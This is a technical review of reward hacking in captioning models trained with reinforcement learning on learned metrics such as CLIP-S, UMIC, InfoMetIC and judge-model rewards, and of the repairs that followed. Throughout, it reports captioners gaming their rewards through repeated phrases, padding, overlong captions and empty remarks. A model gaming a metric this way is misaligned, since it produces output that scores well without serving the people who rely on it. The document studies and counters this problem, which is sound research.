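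The new term brought CIDEr back up from 11.2 to 71.0 and BLEU-4 from 6.2 to 16.9. The seven printed captions are now 10 to 16 words long, and all of them end. The airport caption becomes "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which mentions the wet ground that the CIDEr-trained model left out.

However, CLIP-S fell from 0.860 to 0.793, and retrieval fell from 42.5% to 35.8%. The captioner kept about a third of its CLIP-S gain over the imitation model but two thirds of its retrieval gain. Much of the lost CLIP-S may have come from filler, which raised the similarity score more than it helped identify the right photograph.

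The two CLIP-S scores are not fully comparable, however. In the project's training script, hosted on Hugging Face, the same network that rewards the CLIP-S-only model also computes its final CLIP-S score. The grammar run uses the retrained text encoder for its reward but an unmodified CLIP for its final score, so some of the difference between 0.860 and 0.793 may come from the change of scorer. The grammar run also changed the text encoder behind CLIP-S and added a reward term, and no run separates the effects of these two changes.

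The grammar head also learned to detect more than bad grammar. Replacing one noun with another can leave a sentence grammatical, but the head still learned to mark it as damaged. Because every intact example was a COCO caption, the head probably learned something closer to "looks like an untouched COCO caption", and part of the recovery in CIDEr may come from a return to COCO's style. Cho and colleagues are right that computing the reward no longer requires references for the image at hand, but references still shaped the reward through the head's training data.

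The head takes only text as input, so it cannot detect whether a fluent caption matches the image. The printed captions include a single zebra "standing together" and a person "walking on a bike". These faults are much milder than the strings of filler, and readers could still tell what the pictures show.

Human raters compared the grammar-trained model's captions with those of two other models on 50 photographs, with ten raters for each question. Overall, they preferred the grammar-trained model's captions to the CIDEr-trained model's in 51.0% of judgements, preferred the CIDEr-trained model's in 30.8%, and rated the rest as ties. Against the imitation model, the split was 49.0% to 41.8%. Cho and colleagues describe both as strong preferences, which fits the first result better than the second. A simple sign test on the second result, with about 500 judgements, gives a p-value of roughly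 0.09 even if every judgement is treated as independent. When raters considered only how well the captions described relations between objects, they preferred the grammar-trained and imitation models almost equally often, at 44.6% and 44.2%.

### Missing references or damaged text

The raters never saw captions from the model trained on CLIP-S alone, so the evidence that its text got worse comes from the metrics and the printed samples. But Cho and colleagues point out that a caption can lose points for a true detail that no reference mentions, such as the blue sign in the cycling scene.

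To measure such detail, they built FineCapEval, a set of 1,000 images, half from COCO and half from Conceptual Captions, a collection of images and captions from the web. For each image, five annotators wrote a detailed caption and separate phrases for the background, the objects and the relations between objects. The detailed captions are the references for CIDEr. The scores for background, objects and relations are the average percentage of words in the annotators' phrases that also occur in the generated caption.

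| Training | Detailed caption (CIDEr) | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement on CIDEr | 12.8 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Reinforcement on CLIP-S | 13.9 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| Reinforcement on CIDEr + CLIP-S | 13.0 | 13.0 | 23.4 | 21.7 |
| Reinforcement on CLIP-S + grammar | 19.3 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

The CLIP-S-trained model scores better than the imitation model in every column, despite the collapse on COCO. But the last three columns don't penalise bad writing, because they ignore word order and surplus words. A 20-word caption therefore has more chances to match than a 10-word one, with no penalty for the extra words.

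The scoring code is even more lenient. As printed in the appendix, it checks whether each of the annotators' words appears anywhere in the caption, even inside another word. "Motion" and "position" both contain "on", so the filler earns credit whenever an annotator has written a phrase such as "car standing on the road". How much this added to the scores is unknown. The grammar-trained model's printed captions are shorter and free of such filler, yet it scores about as well in all three columns, so at least some of the detail was probably real.

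The column for detailed captions is more revealing, since CIDEr does depend on phrases. Against these references, the CLIP-S-trained model scored 13.9 and the imitation model 13.5. The gap should have been much larger if the CLIP-S-trained model's only problem had been that COCO's references lack detail. Length even favoured the CLIP-S-trained model, because the published examples of these detailed captions mostly run to 20 words or more, so CIDEr penalises short captions more heavily than 20-word ones. The grammar-trained model, which gave much the same kind of detail in readable sentences, scored 19.3.

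The retrieval score of 42.5% is not an independent check either, because the reward and the retrieval test apparently use the same CLIP network, ViT-B/32. Cho and colleagues name it as their retrieval model, and the copy of their scoring code also loads it. The captioner's image features come from a different CLIP network. The retrieval score does carry some information beyond CLIP-S, because a word that raised a caption's similarity to every photograph equally would not help to find the right one. The captions became more specific by CLIP's measure, but a person searching for the photograph might not find them more specific.

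Human captions give a sense of how much unmentioned details can lower a caption's scores. Chen and colleagues scored human captions at 85.4 on CIDEr and 21.7 on BLEU-4. The CLIP-S-trained model scored far lower, at 11.2 and 6.2. The grammar-trained model came much closer, at 71.0 and 16.9, although the two sets of test photographs differ.

Length accounts for part of the fall in CIDEr. COCO references average 10.5 words, and a 20-word caption scored against one of that length keeps about 29% of its CIDEr-D score. That reduction would lower the imitation model's 110.3 to about 31, so the text must have deteriorated in other ways to reach 11.2. The excess length is also a fault in itself, since the extra words in the printed captions are mostly repetition and filler.

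The grammar run provides the best evidence that most of the CIDEr loss came from poor writing. The grammar head has no access to the image and cannot distinguish details that the references omit from those they include. Adding its score to the reward nevertheless restored 60 of the 99 CIDEr points lost by training on CLIP-S, while background and relation scores on FineCapEval rose slightly and object scores fell by less than a point. True details missing from the references, longer captions and odd wording that the head missed could each explain some of the remaining 39 points.

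## Five learned captioning metrics used as rewards

*Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the collapse that Cho and colleagues saw was peculiar to CLIP-S by training one captioner on five learned metrics in turn, including CLIP-S. A learned metric scores captions with a trained neural network instead of a fixed formula like CIDEr's. All five scores rose, but almost all the captions became repetitive or incoherent. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

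### Training as a test of a metric

The usual test of a metric is how well it agrees with human ratings of existing captions. Ma and colleagues used training as a different kind of test. If a metric gives high scores to some kind of bad caption, a captioner trained on it will probably start to write such captions. They tested these metrics, none of which needs references when it scores a caption:

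- UMIC, which Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, built from UNITER, a network that processes an image and a caption together. They trained it further to score human captions above damaged ones.
- CLIP-S.
- BLIPScore, the same calculation with a newer image-text network, BLIP, in place of CLIP.
- InfoMetIC, from Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *InfoMetIC*, which adds a score for how accurate the caption's words are to a score for how much of the image they cover.
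- InfoMetIC-plus, which adds CLIP similarity to InfoMetIC.

The captioner was a transformer with a vocabulary of 9,487 words. It learned to imitate COCO captions for 15 epochs and then trained for 20 epochs with SCST on one metric alone. Ma and colleagues changed SCST slightly by dividing the advantage by the default caption's score:

advantage = (m(sampled caption) − m(default caption)) / |m(default caption)|

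where m is the metric. The size of a training step therefore depends on the relative improvement, which makes metrics with different scales easier to compare. The loss has no KL penalty.

| Reward | Rewarded metric, before | Rewarded metric, after | CIDEr | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | – | – | 110.5 | 75.0 | 33.1 | 55.7 | 27.4 |
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 49.5 | 14.8 | 43.0 | 24.8 |
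| CLIP-S | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 | 55.6 | 21.3 | 48.1 | 27.3 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 53.6 | 19.7 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 51.7 | 18.8 | 45.9 | 26.9 |

CIDEr fell by between 38% and 68%, and BLEU-4 by between 36% and 55%. METEOR stayed within half a point of its starting value with four of the five rewards, and fell by only 0.1 with CLIP-S. A researcher who checked only METEOR would have concluded that the training was almost harmless. Longer captions can match more of a reference, which probably offset the METEOR points lost to repetition.

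The printed captions leave little doubt that the text got worse. For a photograph of a dog on a rug, the imitation model produced a plain sentence that mentioned a tennis ball, while the BLIPScore-trained model's caption ends "with a white ball with a white ball with a white". The UMIC-trained model described a green bus as "near some trees and some trees and some green trees and some". About half of the printed captions break off mid-phrase. Ma and colleagues found such faults in nearly every test-set caption.

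With CLIP-S, the damage was milder than in Cho and colleagues' run, where CIDEr fell to 11.2. The reward also rose less, by about 0.04 on their scale, compared with 0.10 in their run. The two captioners differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the damage grows with the gain in reward.

### Why agreement with people missed the flaws

All these metrics had done well on the usual test, which is agreement with human ratings. *InfoMetIC* reports significantly better agreement than earlier metrics on several benchmarks, yet using InfoMetIC-plus as the reward lowered CIDEr more than using any of the others except UMIC.

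Much of the explanation lies in the captions that people rated. One standard collection, Flickr8K-Expert, has some 17,000 ratings. Hessel and colleagues describe a scale from 1, for a caption unrelated to the image, to 4, for one that describes it without errors. Lee and colleagues point out that people wrote every caption in this collection, either for the same photograph or for a different one. Nearly all the captions are therefore readable, and the ratings mostly reflect whether a caption matches its picture. A metric that ignores repetition is not penalised on this test because the captions contain almost none.

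Lee and colleagues saw this as a weakness and collected ratings of 1,000 captions from four captioning models on three criteria, including fluency. UMIC agreed with these ratings slightly better than CIDEr did (rank correlations of 0.328 and 0.307). But none of the four models had been trained on UMIC, so the comparison does not show the effects of using it as a reward.

UMIC is a particularly instructive case because its designers had anticipated repetition. They trained it on four kinds of bad caption:

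- captions with about 30% of their words replaced, using only nouns, verbs and adjectives;
- captions belonging to other images, half of them chosen for similarity to the right image;
- captions with random words repeated or removed;
- captions with their words in a different order.

Despite this, training on UMIC did the most damage of the five metrics, probably because its negatives (the examples a metric is trained to score low) didn't cover the kind of repetition the captioner produced. Lee and colleagues' program repeated single words, as in a caption ending "suitcase suitcase", while the captioner repeated whole phrases joined by "and" or "with". Each phrase is grammatical on its own and names something in the picture.

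InfoMetIC's training may even have encouraged padding. When a photograph had several human captions, Hu, Chen and colleagues trained the metric to give a higher coverage score to the one with the most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This makes sense for human captions, where more content words usually mean more detail, but a captioning model can also add content words by repeating itself. The other negative examples were captions from the wrong image and captions with one content word swapped. Neither kind is repetitive or badly formed, so the metric had no examples that would teach it to penalise such text.

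### Retraining the metric on the captioner's bad output

Ma and colleagues' repair, which they call Self-Improving, uses the broken captions as training data. They applied it to CLIP-S:

1. Train the captioner on the original CLIP-S until its captions break down.
2. Have this captioner describe all 113,287 training photographs, and pair each result with one human caption of the same photograph.
3. Retrain CLIP to score the human captions above the generated ones.
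4. Train a captioner again with the retrained CLIP-S as its reward.

Step 3 adapts CLIP's original matching task. For a batch of n photographs there are 2n captions, of which the first n come from people and the rest from the captioner. The loss for photograph i is

−log [ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(vᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

where vᵢ is the photograph's vector, tᵢ the vector of its human caption and s a scaling factor, and the sum runs over all 2n captions. The loss falls when the human caption's similarity rises relative to the others, including the broken caption of the same photograph. That broken caption usually names the right objects, so CLIP can only tell the two apart by how they are written. A second loss term matches each human caption to its photograph, as in ordinary CLIP training.

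According to the published pseudocode, this retraining changes only the last layers, which project the image and text features into the shared space. If the real code does the same, the features from CLIP's text encoder already contained enough information to recognise broken captions, but the similarity score barely reflected it.

Ma and colleagues retrained another copy of CLIP on the human captions alone, to control for the possibility that retraining on COCO could improve the metric even without the negatives.

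They did not ask people to rate the new captions. Instead, they had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, score captions from eight captioners for each of the 5,000 test photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their instructions told it to consider accuracy, coherence and repetition. Expressed out of 100, the average score of the captioner trained on the repaired metric was

- 19 to 29 points above those of the captioners trained on the five original metrics;
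- 8.9 points above that of the captioner trained on the control metric;
- 5.7 points above that of the imitation model.

These differences imply that the imitation model scored 14 to 23 points higher than the captioners trained on the original metrics. By this measure, reinforcement learning on an unrepaired metric was worse than no reinforcement learning, while training on the repaired version brought a modest improvement. The comparison may be biased, because the prompt, as printed, shows all eight captions together in a fixed order, and GPT-4V is itself a learned judge whose errors could favour one style of caption.

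The printed examples are consistent with the ratings. The control captioner described a pair of scissors beside "a blue and blue cloth with a blue and", and filled another caption with the word "wooden". The captioner trained with the repaired metric wrote "a blue pair of scissors next to a blue cloth". The control metric had been trained on the same human captions, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the negative examples.

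### What the Flaws Caption score measures

Ma and colleagues also built a benchmark, Flaws Caption, from 5,000 photographs with ten captions each, five written by people and five flawed. A metric passes on a photograph if it gives the highest score to one of the human captions. The repair changed this score far more than it changed agreement with people, measured on Flickr8K-Expert as a rank correlation multiplied by 100:

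| Version of CLIP-S | Agreement with people | Flaws Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Retrained on human captions only | 57.4 | 56.3 |
| Retrained with the captioner's bad output | 56.3 | 96.6 |

The two retrained versions differ by about one point in agreement with people and by 40 points on Flaws Caption. The version that agrees slightly better with people is the one that led to broken captions when used as a reward.

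Half the captions for each photograph are human, so picking at random would score 50. UMIC scored 31.3, InfoMetIC 31.8 and InfoMetIC-plus 40.8. All three did worse than chance, so they tend to score flawed captions higher than human ones. They also lowered CIDEr the most when used as rewards. BLIPScore, which lowered CIDEr the least, scored highest among the unrepaired metrics, at 58.4.

The 96.6 is less impressive than it looks. Ma and colleagues do not explain how they made the flawed captions, but there are five per photograph, the same as the number of captioners they had trained on flawed metrics. If the flawed captions are those captioners' outputs, some come from the captioner that supplied the negative training examples, and the rest contain similar repetition. The human captions come from the same collection as the positive training examples. In that case, the score shows that the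 metric learned to recognise a fault it had been trained on, but is little evidence that it can recognise faults it had never encountered.

The second round of captioner training is a stronger test, because the captioner could have learned to write any other kind of text that the repaired metric overrated. The samples and the GPT-4V ratings suggest that it did not, at least in this amount of training. But Ma and colleagues report no CIDEr or BLEU scores for this captioner, and they ran the cycle only once.

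### Self-Cap and the source of the negatives

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar repair called Self-Cap and measures repetition directly. It also tests PAC-S, a variant of CLIP-S whose network was trained further on cleaner captions, some written by people and some by machines.

To collect negatives, they trained two captioners, one on the reference-based version of CLIP-S and the other on the reference-based version of PAC-S. Each photograph then had one human caption and two bad ones, and they retrained CLIP to pick out the human caption. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. They then used the retrained CLIP as the only reward for a new captioner.

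The table shows the results for captioners that use image features from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Rep-1 is the average number of repeated single words in a caption, and Rep-2 is the average number of repeated two-word sequences.

| Reward | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE | CLIP-S | Rep-1 | Rep-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 109.8 | 28.1 | 20.3 | 0.743 | 1.52 | 0.11 |
| CIDEr | 126.8 | 29.2 | 21.2 | 0.739 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
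| CLIP-S | 3.1 | 24.7 | 21.2 | 0.804 | 11.76 | 5.17 |
| PAC-S | 32.2 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 0.799 | 5.45 | 1.59 |
| Self-Cap | 72.0 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 0.780 | 2.71 | 0.50 |

Training on CLIP-S increased repeated words almost eightfold and reduced CIDEr to nearly zero. SPICE still rose from 20.3 to 21.2, the same gain as when CIDEr was the reward, so it is even less useful than METEOR for detecting this kind of damage.

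Moratelli and colleagues observed that the captioner appeared to hack the metric "within a few steps". They give no training curve, but if they are right, a run stopped before the captions broke down would have had little time to add useful detail.

Self-Cap removed most of the repetition and kept about 60% of the CLIP-S gain, but its captions still contain nearly twice as many repeated words as the imitation model's, and its CIDEr is 38 points lower. Some of the CIDEr gap may come from accurate details that the references lack, as in the earlier CLIP-S experiment. Moratelli and colleagues report no human ratings that would show how much.

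The repair also worked on photographs from outside COCO, so the metric had learned more than which phrases suit COCO's test photographs. On nocaps, which was chosen to include objects that COCO lacks, a captioner with a different CLIP image encoder, ViT-B/32, scored 9.8 on CIDEr when trained with CLIP-S as the reward and 46.3 with Self-Cap. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, the scores were 1.3 and 27.0.

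An ablation varied the source of the negatives. Besides the two captioners' outputs, Moratelli and colleagues tried negatives made by a program that repeated, removed, swapped or replaced words in human captions. They designed it to imitate the errors they had seen in CLIP-trained captioners. All rows use ViT-B/32 features:

| Negatives used to retrain CLIP | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Program-made | 41.2 | 27.4 |
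| From the CLIP-S-trained captioner | 57.3 | 27.5 |
| From the PAC-S-trained captioner | 78.9 | 27.4 |
| From both captioners | 81.4 | 27.3 |
| From both captioners, plus program-made | 60.4 | 27.3 |

The same captioner scored 1.1 on CIDEr with unrepaired CLIP-S as the reward, so even the program-made negatives helped a good deal. But the captioners' own errors worked much better as negatives, and using both kinds together was worse than using the captioners' errors alone. This fits with UMIC, whose rule-made negatives had not prevented repeated phrases. A captioner's own output contains the errors that the reward encourages, so nobody has to guess them in advance.

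But program-made negatives can work well in a different design. Cho and colleagues' grammar reward used only program-made negatives, and its captions reached a CIDEr of 71.0, about the same as Self-Cap's 72.0 with a similar image encoder. Moratelli and colleagues also counted fewer repetitions in its captions than in Self-Cap's. Cho and colleagues gave grammar its own term in the reward, whereas Self-Cap uses a single similarity score for both content and grammar. Making the negatives by program may therefore do less harm when the reward scores grammar separately.

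### Attacks and repairs since 2025

The captioner in *L-CLIPScore* wrote captions full of repeated visual words when it was trained on similarity alone. Its similarity score was 82.3, compared with 76.3 for a captioner trained on CIDEr, but its CIDEr score was 47.2, compared with 114.5. The METEOR scores again differed much less, at 24.1 and 26.5. A reward that also compared the caption with the closest human reference raised CIDEr to 79.1 and left similarity almost unchanged at 82.2.

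The same concern arises in audio captioning. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) trains a captioner with a reward model of human preferences and identifies overlong captions and repeated words as known forms of reward hacking.

Designers of new metrics have also begun to use Ma and colleagues' findings. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore*, trained a metric in two stages. In the first, it learned to tell correct captions from several kinds of incorrect ones, including captions with repeated nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and captions with shuffled words or sentences, an idea they credit to Ma and colleagues. In the second, it learned to predict human ratings. To see what the first stage contributed, they also trained a version without it. For the larger of their two models, the results were:

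| Test | Without the first stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, Flickr8K-Expert | 57.8 | 60.2 |
| Agreement with people, Composite | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| Detecting a wrong object (average precision) | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| Detecting errors in long captions (accuracy) | 76.1 | 90.5 |

The first stage made a large difference to error detection but little or none to agreement with people. Gomes and colleagues conclude that testing agreement is not enough to assess a metric. Their results support this for factual errors, but their benchmarks do not test for repeated phrases. The metric's negative examples of repetition were generated by a program, as UMIC's were. They suggest using the metric as a reward but did not train a captioner on it.

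The reported agreement between learned metrics and human ratings can also be inflated. *Polaris*, a benchmark of human caption ratings, shares many samples with the training data of some metrics. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) retrained a metric without the duplicates, and its rank correlation with the ratings fell by 3.7 points overall and by 6.5 points on the duplicated samples. Removing the same number of other samples did not lower the correlation, so the drop was not due to having less training data.

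Tests on deliberately damaged captions come closer to showing whether a metric will work as a reward, but the kind of damage matters. *BRACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reference-free metrics for audio captions on pairs in which human annotators had picked the better caption. The best metric based on audio-text similarity reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 70.0. A language model made some of the bad captions by cutting captions to fewer than five words and adding errors such as incomplete sentences. Captioners trained on similarity scores usually fail in the opposite way, by writing long and repetitive text, so a metric could do well on such pairs and still reward padding.

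## Detailed captions from large multimodal models

By 2025, most new captioners were language models that accept images, and they wrote captions of a paragraph or more. Counting shared word sequences works poorly on such texts, since two accurate paragraphs about one photograph may have few phrases in common. Researchers therefore use language models to score the captions, often for both the reward and the evaluation. Over-optimised captioners still repeat phrases, but much of the damage is now overlong descriptions, invented details and empty remarks about mood.

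### Rewarding captions that answer questions

CapRL, a training method first published in 2025, starts from the idea that a good caption should let someone who cannot see the picture answer questions about it. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extend the method to video and describe how it works:

1. Large multimodal models write multiple-choice questions about each training image. A filter keeps a question only if a model answers it correctly with the image and wrongly without it, which removes questions that common knowledge or the wording gives away.
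2. The captioner samples a group of captions for the image.
3. A text-only language model answers questions about the image from each caption alone.
4. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward in GRPO training.

CapRL++ draws eight questions per caption and shuffles the answer options each time, because the text-only model favours options in certain positions. With only one question per caption, the reward was noisier and the trained captioners scored lower.

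Asking a model to grade the captions directly had failed in two opposite ways. With the reward model UnifiedReward as the judge, captions shrank until the captioner wrote only ":description". Yang and colleagues attribute this to the many short captions in UnifiedReward's training data. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the small open model they were training, graded its own captions, it learned to write long passages only loosely connected to the image.

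In the Prism framework, a text-only model again answers questions from the captions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 39.9 before training, 38.4 after training with UnifiedReward, 42.5 with itself as the judge, and 48.3 with the question-based reward. The last score equals that of a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, about 24 times as many. But Prism follows almost the same procedure as the question-based reward, so a high score mainly confirms that the training worked as intended.

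The question-based reward has its own weakness in that it favours long captions. The captioner never sees the questions, so any extra detail might contain an answer, and a false detail lowers the reward only if a question concerns it. In runs without a length term, captions kept growing until more than 30% of them hit the length limit. CapRL++ therefore adds a term that is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. With this term, caption length stabilised, and the shorter captions did about as well on several video benchmarks.

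In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked the correctness of captions, meaning the share of their claims that are true of the image, during training with a question-based reward. The reward kept rising, but correctness dropped markedly late in the run. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, and one of the few captioning cases in which researchers plotted it over time. To counter it, CCCaption adds a second reward term, for which a judge model checks each claim in the caption against the image.

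More complete captions are not always less accurate. On the image benchmark HAT, CapRL++ raised coverage from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. On the video benchmark DREAM-1K, however, it raised recall from 33.4 to 45.4 but lowered precision from 89.4 to 82.3. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in precision partly to the errors that come with longer captions and partly to correct details that the reference captions lack.

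### One captioner on three benchmarks

At Apple, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, tested the published CapRL-3B captioner and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on three benchmarks with different notions of quality:

- CaptionQA measures how well a text-only model can answer questions from the caption.
- DCScore splits the caption into single claims and checks how many are correct and how much of a human reference they cover.
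- CapArena has a judge model compare the caption with another captioner's. A win counts +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the total is scaled so that losing every comparison would give −100.

| Captioner | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (base) | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 | 403 |

CapRL-3B's score on CaptionQA, the benchmark closest to CapRL's reward, rose by 12.6 points, and its DCScore rose by 5.3. But its CapArena score fell by 16.6 points, and its captions became three times as long. Outside captioning, it also scored lower on two tests of reading text in images and documents, although its average over ten vision benchmarks barely changed.

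The printed samples suggest why a judge might prefer the base model. CapRL-3B's caption for a carved pumpkin has ten numbered sections, mentions a piece of paper with the number 4 on it, "possibly part of a shopping basket", and breaks off mid-sentence. Its caption for a photograph of a weathered statue describes spots on the stone arm as "possibly ants or insects" and a second stone hand at the edge of the picture as a gardener's gloved hand. A question about the bird on the statue's head would not reveal these errors.

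Tang and colleagues found the opposite on CapArena. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, CapRL-3B scored 17.56 and its base model scored −6.89. The two laboratories' scores for the base model differ by 27 points, which is more than the drop Apple found. The most likely cause is that the laboratories used different judges, though the prompts and length settings may also have differed. Both laboratories used a model as the judge, so these results don't show whether people prefer CapRL-3B's captions to the base model's.

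### Removing one reward term at a time

BalCapRL is also the name of Apple's own training method, which was designed to avoid such trade-offs. Its reward has three terms:

- Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are true and that refer to something a person could point to in the image.
- Recall is the share of the reference caption's claims that the caption covers.
- The linguistic term is a judge model's average rating for clarity, fluency and coherence. It drops to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

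GPT-4o-mini splits the captions into claims and judges them, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the references. For the ablation, Ye and colleagues gave the three terms equal weights, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and then repeated the training with one component missing:

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
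| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| No linguistic term | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No precision term | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall term | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |
| Older references, by GPT-4V | 46.8 | 73.6 | −17.3 | 152 |
| No separate normalisation | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Without the linguistic term, the captioner beat the full method on DCScore and CaptionQA, but its CapArena score fell by 39 points, to about the level of CapRL-3B. A researcher using only the first two benchmarks would have concluded that the term was useless.

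Poor style may not have caused the fall, because removing the linguistic term also removed the length limits, which work through it. Another experiment kept the term and raised only the upper limit, from two to three times the length of the reference. Average length grew to 313 and CapArena fell to −62.7, lower than without the term, so excess length probably explains much of the fall. However, CapArena did not fall steadily as the limit rose further. It was −54.0, −72.0 and −36.7 with limits of four, five and six times the reference length.

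Captioners can also exploit the reward by writing shorter captions. When Ye and colleagues removed the lower limit on length, average caption length fell to 80 and DCScore fell to 39.4. A precision term rewards captions that make few claims because they have fewer chances to be wrong.

Removing the precision term lowered DCScore below the base model's but hardly affected CapArena, so the CapArena judge apparently missed many factual errors or gave them little weight. Removing the recall term made little difference. The 7-point drop in CapArena may be noise, since what looks like the same full method scores −12.0 in this ablation and −19.0 in the experiments on length.

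Without the pointing rule, the captioner did worse than the base model on all three benchmarks. Its caption for a picture of three stone blocks praises the "balance and harmony" of the arrangement and ends with a tribute to the beauty of the natural world. A judge that checks claims against the image is unlikely to reject such remarks, so they raise precision, and they are fluent enough to score well on the linguistic term. Like the phrase "in the background" for the audio captioner trained on CIDEr, they are safe to add to almost any caption.

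### Normalising each term separately

The last row of the table concerns how the reward terms are combined. Ordinary GRPO adds up a caption's reward terms, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. BalCapRL normalises each term in this way before adding them together. The technique comes from GDPO, a variant of GRPO published earlier in 2026.

Suppose a captioner samples three captions for one image, and the reward has two equally weighted terms, coverage and language. Caption A is short, B is balanced, and C is a long list that covers most of the image but reads badly.

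| Caption | Coverage | Language | Total | Advantage, total normalised | Advantage, terms normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.06 | −1.30 | −1.22 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | +0.17 | +1.22 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.62 | +1.13 | 0.00 |

Ordinary GRPO mostly reinforces the long list because the coverage scores vary much more than the language scores, with standard deviations of 0.245 and 0.033, so coverage determines the total. Normalising the two terms separately puts them on the same scale. C's lead in coverage and its deficit in language then cancel out, and training reinforces B instead. Finally, BalCapRL rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which does not change the order within a group.

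Dividing a term by its standard deviation in effect changes its weight. In this group, language gets 7.5 times the weight of coverage. If the two terms had the same spread and the same weight, both would be divided by the same number, and the three advantages would have the same proportions as in ordinary GRPO.

Ye and colleagues justify the method differently. They prove that ordinary GRPO gives the same advantage to any two captions with the same total reward, even if one is accurate but clumsy and the other fluent but wrong, and they argue that separate normalisation preserves the distinction. But separate normalisation also gives each caption a single number, so two quite different captions can still tie. In practice, the method helps because the weights adapt to each group, so a term with a wide spread cannot dominate the others. However, a term with a very narrow spread gets a large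 weight even if its small differences are only noise in the judge's ratings.

In the ablation, the captioner trained with ordinary normalisation scored below the base model on all three benchmarks. The effect is large, but the comparison used equal weights, and hand-tuned weights might have closed part of the gap. Constrained optimisation, which sets a minimum for some terms while raising others, can also keep one term from dominating.

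### Precision and recall in video captions

If a captioner can raise precision by saying less and recall by saying more, training it on either metric alone should lower the other. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this at Tencent in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate captions by Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, then applied GRPO on 8,000 videos with different rewards. A language model splits each caption into claims, and a vision model checks them against the video. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that the video supports. Recall is the share of claims in the reference that are matched by supported claims in the caption.

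The table shows results on DREAM-1K, which has its own way of extracting and matching events:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 31.37 | 38.75 | 34.67 |
| One judgement of the whole caption | 36.53 | 38.35 | 37.42 |
| Precision only | 43.09 | 34.59 | 38.38 |
| Recall only | 36.35 | 39.93 | 38.06 |
| Precision and recall, simple version | 42.03 | 35.99 | 38.78 |
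| Precision and recall, final version | 48.21 | 36.26 | 41.39 |

Training on precision alone raised precision by almost 12 points but lowered recall by about 4. Training on recall alone raised recall by about a point and, unexpectedly, raised precision by 5. The definition of recall may explain the gain in precision. A claim counts towards recall only if the video supports it, so a model can't raise its score by inventing events that might be in the reference. This recall term therefore also checks accuracy, whereas CapRL's questions do so only for the details they cover.

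The trade-off is also weaker on a second benchmark, VCapsBench, where the precision-only captioner covered slightly more than the imitation model (77.76 against 77.51). Each row appears to come from a single training run, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the judge models limited how many repeats they could run. Differences of about a point may therefore mean little. The final version also reached higher precision than the version trained on precision alone, which is odd and makes the exact order of the rows uncertain.

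The final version gives half credit to true claims that the reference lacks, so that the captioner is not penalised for mentioning them. Recall needs a cap on this credit. Suppose the reference contains 10 claims, and a caption matches 6 of them and adds 20 other true ones. Without a cap, the extra claims add 10 to both the numerator and the denominator, raising recall from 6/10 to 16/20, or 0.80. The cap limits the extra claims counted to the number of reference claims the caption missed, here 4, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. In experiments without the cap, the captioner sometimes padded captions with correct but redundant details, which a truth check does not prevent.

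### Where long captions go wrong

A reward for the whole caption also does not reflect where in the text the faults occur. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided captions from six captioners into quarters in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* and compared each sentence with the claims in a detailed human description. They labelled a sentence supported if it matched a claim, contradicted if it conflicted with one, and generic if it did neither.

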